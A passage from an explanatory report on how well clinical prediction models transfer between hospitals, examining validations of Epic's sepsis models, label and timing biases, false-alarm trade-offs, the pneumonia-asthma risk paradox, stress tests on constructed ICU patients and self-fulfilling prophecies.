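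Under this law, if 400,000 external patients are worth 4,000 local ones, then 1.6 million are worth 8,000 and 6.4 million are worth 16,000. Doubling the value takes four times as many external patients. A small hospital can gain a lot from external data because they are easier to obtain than more patients of its own. For a hospital that already has tens of thousands of records, the number of external patients needed to match them quickly exceeds what public databases contain.

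The foundation model performed at new hospitals about as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients. This is within the range that Londschien and colleagues found for much simpler tree models on adult databases. Comparing reported ranges cannot settle which approach is better, but the foundation model has no obvious advantage. A developer could also combine the two approaches by adding a penalty to a model trained on more hospitals.

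### Newer methods with larger claims

Some recent papers report much larger improvements than 1% to 4%. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces UdonCare, a method that groups patients using the hierarchy of their diagnosis codes, then tries to remove from each patient's data the information that only identifies the group. For predicting death after discharge, the paper reports an area under the precision-recall curve up to 12.8% higher than the strongest competing method's.

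The absolute rise is from 14.1% to 15.9%. This result comes from the older MIMIC database, where the team trained on patients with Medicare or Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes mainly for older and poorer people, and tested on patients with private insurance. In the newer MIMIC database, they trained on earlier admissions and tested on those after 2017. Both are sensible tests of whether a model works on different patients. But all the patients were treated at the same Boston hospital, so the main results do not show how well the method works with another hospital's equipment and prescribing habits.

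The baseline was also low, since ordinary training (ERM) had an AUROC of 0.55 on the privately insured patients, barely better than guessing. In Rockenschaub and colleagues' tests on unseen databases, ERM predicted death with an AUROC of at least 0.79. The tasks differ, since they predicted death in the ICU using vital signs and laboratory values, while UdonCare relied on codes from earlier admissions. Still, a model with almost no information is easier to improve, and UdonCare's method might add much less to a good bedside model.

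*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents ExtraCare, which also learns from the records of patients in the target group, without their outcomes. This advantage is realistic because a hospital has such records before it has reviewed any labels. The reported F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 9% to 16% higher than that of a model with no adaptation, but several competing methods achieved much of the same improvement.

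| Test | No adaptation | Strongest rival | ExtraCare |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, next diagnoses | 61.1 | 64.3 | 68.6 |
| eICU, heart failure | 72.8 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| OCHIN, next diagnoses | 63.8 | 71.8 | 74.1 |
| OCHIN, heart failure | 74.9 | 83.0 | 85.4 |

Compared with the strongest rival in each test, ExtraCare scored 4.3 points higher for diagnoses on eICU, 0.2 lower for heart failure, and 2.3 higher in both tests on OCHIN, a collection of records from American clinics. The OCHIN tests in the table compare patients before and after 2021, so they measure change over time, while the eICU tests train on hospitals in the Northeast and South and test on hospitals in the West and Midwest.

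Zhang and colleagues found no loss of performance between eICU regions, but here a model trained in the target regions scored 8.6 points higher for diagnoses than one without adaptation. This may be because Zhang and colleagues predicted death from measurements such as vital signs, while ExtraCare predicts which diagnosis codes a patient will receive next, and coding habits can vary between regions more than physiology does. If so, part of ExtraCare's gain comes from predicting how staff in another region fill in their records, which would be more useful for billing than for doctors.

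### The next hospital

A study with 400,000 patients can measure a model's error in each database precisely, but nine databases give only nine measurements of a method's benefit from which to estimate how it varies between hospitals. Suppose a method reduces the error by an average of 1% across the nine hospitals, with a standard deviation of 1% between hospitals. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.2% to 1.8%, so the method probably helps on average. The 95% prediction interval for a tenth hospital runs from −1.4% to 3.4%, so the method could easily make predictions worse there.

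Even this calculation assumes that the tenth hospital resembles the other nine as closely as they resemble each other. The public databases come from hospitals with electronic records good enough to share and staff willing to prepare them. A small hospital with fewer blood tests and a different record system may fall outside their range. Even well-equipped hospitals differ enough that VREx improved kidney injury prediction in the Swiss database but worsened it in the three others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that each method assumes a different kind of stability between domains and nobody can test the assumption in advance.

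A hospital can get more direct evidence by running the external model on its own past patients. If there are enough records, Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend also training a simple model on some of these patients and comparing the two models on the rest. Their sepsis model trained on eICU seemed to work slightly better on MIMIC, the Boston data, than on eICU, with AUROCs of 0.769 and 0.749. But a model trained on MIMIC had an AUROC of 0.824 on MIMIC.

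## The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had published a test of it. The model comes with Epic Systems' electronic health record software, which serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Researchers have since tested the model or its successor at more than twenty hospitals, and their results varied widely.

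### A disease without a clear starting time

About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report that each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Doctors may treat the most obviously ill patients first, so the effect of the delay itself could be different.

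The early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many patients who will recover at home. No single test settles the diagnosis, so researchers identify sepsis in old records by rules. Three are common in the United States:

- Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, shown by a culture and antibiotics, and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades how badly six organ systems are failing.
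- SEP-1, the basis for official quality reports on hospitals, requires at least two signs of inflammation together with organ dysfunction.
- The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed for surveillance, requires a culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction, under its own criteria.

Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. They also compared each with scores from the newer version of Epic's model.

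| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The patients and the predictions are the same in every row, so the differences in AUROC come entirely from the label.

Researchers who use the same definition of sepsis may still disagree about when it began. For Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues set onset at the first culture or antibiotic, while Lichtner (2026), *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, set it at the rise in the SOFA score. If a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics at eight in the morning, and a blood test at two in the afternoon shows failing kidneys, which raises the SOFA score, then an alert at noon is four hours late by Dutta's rule and two hours early by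 Lichtner's.

### A label taken from bills

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model, a regularised logistic regression, on about 405,000 patient encounters recorded at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

Epic used billing codes to label which patients had sepsis. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the first independent test of the model, said that departments and hospitals bill for sepsis differently. Epic also defined the time of onset as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Its training data had few examples of patients whose sepsis the staff overlooked,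 who most need a warning system.

Including antibiotics among the model's inputs made this worse. A doctor who suspects sepsis prescribes antibiotics, the prescription raises the score, and the doctor then gets an alert for the sepsis they already suspect.

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. By 2021, 170 of its customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it. They could switch it on inside software they already had. Singh's team also blamed loose federal rules for the model's rapid spread, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

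### The Michigan test

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record either met the CDC's surveillance criteria or had a sepsis diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. By this standard, 7% of the stays involved sepsis.

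The AUROC was 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The published totals give these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The Epic sepsis model flagged 18% of all stays. Its sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Its specificity was 83% and its positive predictive value was 12%.

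Epic objected that the hospital had chosen a low threshold. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said this threshold would suit a rapid response team trying to catch more possible cases, while doctors and nurses on the ward should use a higher one. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed, and its AUROC would have been the same.

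Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* describes the opposite problem in a later comparison, in which older sepsis scores gave alerts sooner than Epic's model. Epic replied that its model had been the most accurate of those compared, and that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers do. Both replies are reasonable about the threshold in question, but tuning has limits, because a hospital that lowers the threshold to get earlier alerts will also get more false ones.

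Epic also disputed the charge of secrecy, saying that its customers could see the full formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. It cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality. The reduction might reflect better warnings or other changes in care.

The dispute about labels is harder to settle. Singh said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and its onset, but was not wrong. A model that predicts billing codes well can still be poor at predicting sepsis. The clinical definition is more relevant for a hospital that wants earlier treatment, though it is also imperfect.

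### How many false alarms are worth one case

Whether the Michigan alerts were worth having depends on W, the number of false alarms staff would accept to find one true case. For a decision threshold p, W = (1 − p)/p.

The model produced about 22 true alerts and 159 false ones per 1,000 stays, for a net benefit of 22 − 159/W. Evaluating every patient for sepsis would find all 66 cases but require 934 needless evaluations, for a net benefit of 66 − 934/W.

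| False alarms accepted per case (W) | Follow the alerts | Evaluate everyone | Evaluate no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10 | −120 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | −27 | 0 |
| 20 | 14 | 20 | 0 |

A hospital does better with the model's alerts than without them only when W is between about 7 and 17. Below 159/22, or about 7, evaluating no one is better. Above about 17, evaluating everyone is better, because 774 patients without sepsis and 44 with it had no alert.

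A nurse who needs two minutes to look at a patient might accept ten false alarms for each true one, but a doctor who has to stop other work and order tests might not. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might be a reasonable balance. That would mean two false alarms for every three true ones, whereas the Michigan alerts had more than seven false alarms for every true one.

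The calculation also overstates the model's usefulness, because it counts every true alert as useful. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards, and 183 did not. Epic pointed to these 183 as patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model found only 7% of the patients missed by clinicians, but 183 is 7% of all patients with sepsis. About 684 (40%) of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed also went without timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged 183 of the roughly 867 patients with sepsis who went without timely antibiotics, or 21%. It flagged 18% of all patients, with or without sepsis, so it did little better than random selection at finding those who most needed an alert.

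If only these patients count as true cases, there were 37 other alerts for each useful one. The alerts then beat both alternatives only if staff would accept between about 37 and 45 false alarms per case. This definition is probably too strict, since some of the 660 patients might have benefited from getting antibiotics an hour sooner.

Repeated alerts add to staff workload. If staff evaluate a patient only at the first alert, they see about eight patients for each one who has sepsis at some point in the stay. If they respond to every high score to find sepsis that will begin within four hours, they make 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

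### Predictions made after the doctor has acted

Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, asked how much of the model's accuracy came from clinicians' own suspicions. They used data from 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They gave each patient the highest score the model had reached by a cutoff time, then varied the cutoff.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
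|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first related order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The related orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 9:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the score rises at 9:30, and the patient meets the criteria at 11:00. This counts as a successful early prediction in the second row, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose.

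The AUROC fell most, to 0.53, when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the blood culture order. With a cut-off at the fluid order, it was 0.61. An earlier cut-off also gives the model fewer measurements, so the missing orders may not explain the whole drop.

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, which may be partly because patients without sepsis were scored for longer. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had more chances to get one high score. If the model ran three times an hour and each score had an independent 1% chance of passing the threshold, 14% of patients would pass it within five hours and 93% within 86. Real scores from the same patient tend to be similar, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes patients without sepsis who have long stays look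 riskier than they are.

Lichtner measured this effect with a different model, trained on intensive care patients in Boston and tested on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. When the test used each patient's highest score, estimated performance rose if patients without sepsis were followed for about as long as those with it. Testing every hourly prediction gave an AUROC of 0.67, while testing a single prediction six hours before onset gave 0.61. Lichtner prefers the hourly test because staff monitor patients continuously.

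Even if a fairer comparison put the Epic model somewhat above 0.47, the gap between 0.87 and 0.62 would remain. A hospital that asks how accurate a model is therefore also needs to ask which predictions the developer counted.

### The same formula at different hospitals

Michigan could have been an unusually difficult place for the model. A team from three universities tested it on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network, between January 2020 and June 2022. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to recognise in very ill people because their blood tests are already abnormal.

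Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained the figures for each hospital. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of encounters involved sepsis. At the two where the model worked best, fewer than 5% of encounters involved sepsis and the AUROC was 0.72. But a hospital with a sepsis rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60, while one with a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of sepsis rates, cancer and other illnesses. The data also come from the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed who was in hospital and how ill they were.

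Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. For the first sepsis model, they combined the nine hospitals with the two Michigan studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65 (confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83 is entirely above that interval. The tools for predicting readmission and death within a year also fell short of Epic's figures.

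The average is a poor guide to what another hospital should expect. Treating the eleven results as independent gives a 95% prediction interval for a twelfth of about 0.50 to 0.79, or from useless to fairly good. The two Michigan studies cover the same hospital in overlapping years, so the results are not fully independent and the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Epic told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covered its first-generation models. This is correct for sepsis, since all three studies tested the first version, but more than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025.

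### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees and uses the Sepsis-3 definition as its label instead of billing codes. Each hospital can retrain it on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated Epic model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, after each system had tuned the model to its own patients. To compare the systems, they chose the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

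| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

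The new model outperformed the first version at every site, and its accuracy barely fell when the team counted only predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

The improvement is smaller than a comparison with the 2021 result suggests. The old model was still running silently at these four systems, where its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new study also included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Most of them are easy to recognise as low-risk, which raises the AUROC. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the new model's AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, the group in which doctors most need help identifying sepsis.

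The second version also cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count the excluded cases as missed, the threshold that detects 60% of the remaining cases detects only 42% of all cases.

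The alerts were also live, so they could affect which patients were counted as having sepsis. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. The team found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the new model, which suggests the effect was small. But all four systems had already been using alerts from the old model, so the rate could have stayed the same even if both models' alerts had raised it.

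Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the scores without showing them to anyone. In their test, cutting off predictions at the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference for Sepsis-3, as expected, because they had defined its onset by those same events. When they cut off predictions at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, a much larger drop than at the other four systems. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the cut-off had probably also changed which patients the test included. We will not know how far the new model still relies on clinicians' suspicions until someone applies one procedure to both datasets.

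False alarms remain common. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues' version detected 82% of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients to find one case. In the four-system study, it took 24 to 69 evaluations to find a case that would begin within four hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make any alert more likely to be correct.

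### Sepsis Watch and other alternatives

Other hospitals have built their own models, such as Sepsis Watch at Duke Health in North Carolina. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across the sites, a spread of about 0.05, compared with 0.18 for Epic's first model across the nine hospitals.

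This is good evidence that a model can work in a health system that did not build it. It does not show that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's second version, which had an AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth, also in Ohio. Summa's patients were all in emergency departments, where sepsis is easier to predict. The four sites also belong to one organisation, so they probably differ less than four unrelated hospitals would. The test used old records, with no staff responding to alerts.

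A fair comparison would run the models on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same cut-off time. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that Epic's second version generally has lower reported accuracy than Sepsis Watch and two other leading models, but higher accuracy than simple scores such as SOFA. Most of these figures come from separate studies, and Dutta and colleagues' results suggest that changing only the definition of sepsis can shift the AUROC by 0.09.

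A model may also help when it is less accurate than its vendor claims. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes such a case in two children's emergency departments. After the alerts began, the average time to the first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, and children received fluids about 17 minutes sooner. Mortality among children with sepsis fell from 6% to just under 5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study compared earlier patients with later ones, so other changes at the hospitals may explain the faster treatment. Only trials of the alerts can separate their effect from the effect of those changes.

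### Can a small hospital test its own model?

Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2023 that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model. Patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. A good test result therefore describes a model's performance in one place during one period, and calling the model "validated" wrongly suggests that this performance is permanent.

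*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published AUROCs for the first version of the Epic sepsis model range from 0.47 to 0.83. Even after local tuning, the score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases with the second version was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases, and nothing in the software would have shown this.

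Many hospitals have no one who can do local testing. According to Fierce Healthcare, an editorial published with the 2021 study called on health systems to support data scientists for this work, but warned that complex models might make local testing impossible. Epic recommends tuning the second version on at least 35,000 encounters, which would take a hospital with 5,000 a year seven years to collect.

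A hospital needs much less data to test a model than to tune it. Dutta and colleagues' study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually rural. Together they had 11,215 visits and 102 cases of Sepsis-3 in five and a half months, enough to estimate the AUROC at 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.92. With about 100 cases, a hospital can estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, but it would distinguish a model that finds 60% of cases from one that finds 33%. Under the SEP-1 definition, the two hospitals had only 19 cases, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

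Some checks need no sepsis labels. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run a model silently before using it. Within a week or two, a small hospital could count how many alerts each nurse would have received, and how many patients had already been given antibiotics when the score first passed the threshold. It could then use its limited time to read the charts of patients with sepsis whom the model missed.

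Small hospitals could also pool their records with similar hospitals nearby, or start from results at hospitals like their own if developers published them. The editorial called for developers to publish their models' performance, inputs and original settings, or to share data and code on request. Epic gives its customers such information, but the documents that Patel and colleagues cite for its accuracy figures still require institutional access.

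## Models that rate dangerously ill patients as low risk

The labels behind Epic's first sepsis model depended on how hospitals billed and when clinicians acted. Death is a more reliable label, but it too depends on what clinicians do. If they treat a dangerous condition well, few patients die of it, and a model trained to predict death will rate patients who have it as low risk.

An example comes from a project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated at home. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published the comparison in 1997. One method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

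Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). People with asthma also tend to seek care sooner (Caruana, 2017, *Transparent ML*). A hospital that used the rule that asthma lowers risk to decide whom to send home would have taken away the treatment that kept these patients alive.

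The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still considered them too risky to use on patients. They assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, but they couldn't inspect the networks to find out what other patterns they had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression because, although it had also learned that asthma lowers risk, they could correct this by changing one weight.

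### Why the test data agreed with the model

Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma and pneumonia die if they go to intensive care, and 20% die if they stay at home. A hospital sends 1,000 such patients to intensive care and records 50 deaths. All 1,000 labels are correct, so experts reviewing them would find no errors. A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk of death. When it is tested on another 10,000 patients who received the same care, about 500 die, so the model appears well calibrated.

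A model that predicted 20% would do badly in this test, although a doctor needs that figure when deciding whether to send someone home. Caruana (2022) notes in a set of slides that a model scores better on the test set if it learns such patterns. He considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who can use a forecast of outcomes under usual care. External validation would not expose the problem either if the other hospitals also send patients with asthma to intensive care.

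### Reading the model

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 11% had died. They used a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

The log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. A doctor can see from each curve how much a given age or temperature raises or lowers the risk. The team also added ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843), so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these data.

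The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. The AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list and reports that the researchers believe the old neural network had also learned these patterns.

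Doctors can delete such a term or redraw its curve, but they first have to notice that it looks wrong. If treatment had made asthma look average instead of safe, its curve would have been close to zero and might not have attracted attention. The team's second model, for hospital readmissions, had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to check carefully. If nearly all patients with asthma went to intensive care, the records contain little information about their risk at home, so a doctor who redraws the curve has to estimate that risk. Removing asthma from the data before training might not work, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing.

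### Testing models on constructed patients

Researchers can also look for dangerous errors by changing a patient's data and checking how the prediction changes, even when nobody can interpret the model's workings. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) did this in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*. They trained models to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data, using 21,139 records from MIMIC-III and 30,681 from eICU. About one in eight of these patients died. They also trained models to predict five-year survival for 248,751 patients with breast cancer and 205,555 with lung cancer.

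The intensive care models included logistic regression, three methods based on decision trees, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The team looked most closely at two LSTMs, which are neural networks that read a series of measurements in order. One, the channel-wise LSTM, processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

To test these models, Pias and colleagues constructed 177,507 patients, nearly all from the records of five real survivors with normal vital signs:

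- In 7,075 cases they changed one vital sign, such as breathing rate, and left everything else normal.
- In 42,500 cases they changed two, and in 126,950 they changed several at once, up to six.
- In 970 cases they changed the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses.
- In 12 cases they used gradient ascent. A program calculates which small changes to a record would most increase the model's error, makes them, and repeats the process. The resulting patients get steadily worse over the 48 hours.

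The next table shows how often three models trained on MIMIC-III recognised the constructed patients as high-risk.

| Constructed patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vital sign dangerously abnormal | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several dangerously abnormal | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Steadily deteriorating | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

For a body temperature below 34 °C, the channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 1% to 8%, well below its alert threshold of 22%. Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as blood pressure increases, although very low and very high pressures are both dangerous. The transformer responded better than the LSTMs but still missed very slow breathing and high fever.

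The team also tried to correct for the small number of deaths in the training data by giving those cases more weight or by generating artificial cases similar to them. This barely helped and sometimes made the models worse. Neither method can add types of patients that are missing from the data.

When the team varied only tumour size, the breast cancer model raised no alerts at any size. For patients who had died, it raised alerts slightly less often when the team set the cancer to grade 4, the fastest-growing, than when they set it to grade 3 (63.9% and 65.8%). The training data had 27 times as many grade 3 cases as grade 4 cases. The lung cancer model did better, raising alerts for 80% of the cases in which the team varied tumour size.

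The study's best-known figure, given in the abstract, is that the models failed to recognise 66% of "the injuries". The team does not show in the main text how it calculated this figure, but uses "injury" there for the patients with altered coma scores, so the figure probably counts those cases. It is a share of constructed patients, so it does not mean that the models would miss two-thirds of the real patients who die.

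### Could these patients exist?

Some of the test cases could not occur in real patients. Pias and colleagues count it as an error that the LSTM gave a lower risk to a patient with eye, motor and verbal scores of 1, 1 and 5 than to one with scores of 2, 2 and 5. The first patient does not open their eyes or move at all, yet holds a normal conversation. Raising only the diastolic blood pressure can push it above the systolic pressure, which is physically impossible. Blood sugar could in principle stay low for 48 hours, but in intensive care a nurse would correct it long before then.

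The labels are also doubtful. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the constructed patients, and the team labelled the other 177,489 using published ranges for vital signs. Any patient whose vital signs stayed in a dangerous range counted as a death. Yet many real patients with one dangerous reading survive, partly because staff treat them. If 15% of such patients die, a model that predicts a 15% risk is right, but the test counts that prediction as a failure when the threshold is 22%.

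Even the 12 deteriorating patients, all confirmed as high-risk by the doctors, do not allow a fair comparison between models. The program started from survivors, so increasing the LSTM's error meant raising its predicted risk of death. The LSTM did best on these patients, but they had been generated to raise its own predictions. Its average predicted risks for those it identified as high-risk were still only 22% to 23%, barely enough for an alert.

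The direction of the predictions is stronger evidence because it does not depend on exactly how many such patients would die. When six vital signs became dangerously high together, the predicted risk should have gone up. Logistic regression lowered it in every case, and the LSTM raised it in only about two-thirds of them. Pias and colleagues say that poor results were somewhat expected because these patients differ greatly from the training data. But hospitals will still meet unusual patients, and the software will produce a risk for them just as it does for anyone else.

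Pias and colleagues conclude that patient data alone are not enough and that developers should build medical knowledge into the system. They suggest simple rules that pick out obviously ill patients before the model rates them, a program that flags patients unlike those in the training data, or a medical language model used as a filter once someone has measured its reliability. They tested none of these. Rules for changes over time would take a lot of work to write, and a filter that is too strict would send staff too many patients to check. Rules also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of, and nobody in the 1990s would have written one about asthma without first seeing the pattern.

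### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the cases so far, the treatment that distorted the model's predictions came from doctors who were not using the model. Once doctors do use it, its predictions can change who gets treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of the side effects. The centre decides to treat only those with the best chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse chance, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

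Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it treated everyone, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survived six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing tumours, but without it only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months. The centre now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 50%.

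| | Predicted survival | Survivors before the model | Survivors with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing (100 patients) | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing (100 patients) | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Within six months, 20 patients die because of the model, but its AUROC rises. The model predicted worse outcomes for patients with fast-growing tumours from the start, and those patients now do much worse than the others. A centre that monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved.

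Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUROC cannot fall in this setting if the treatment harms nobody and the centre reserves it for patients with a good predicted outcome. The proof assumes two kinds of patient in fixed proportions and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. It holds however accurate the model was on old records. The AUROC can also rise without harm. If a hospital that treated no one starts giving an effective treatment to the patients with the best outlook, the AUROC rises because those patients do even better. In the team's simulations, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC without extreme treatment effects.

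Doctors do use predictions to decide when to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is unlikely to help. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. This rule excludes certain patients who have had a stem cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* explains that a prophecy can hinder learning even when it does not change the outcome, because when a patient dies without treatment, doctors cannot tell from the record whether the patient would have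 died with it too.

### What calibration can reveal

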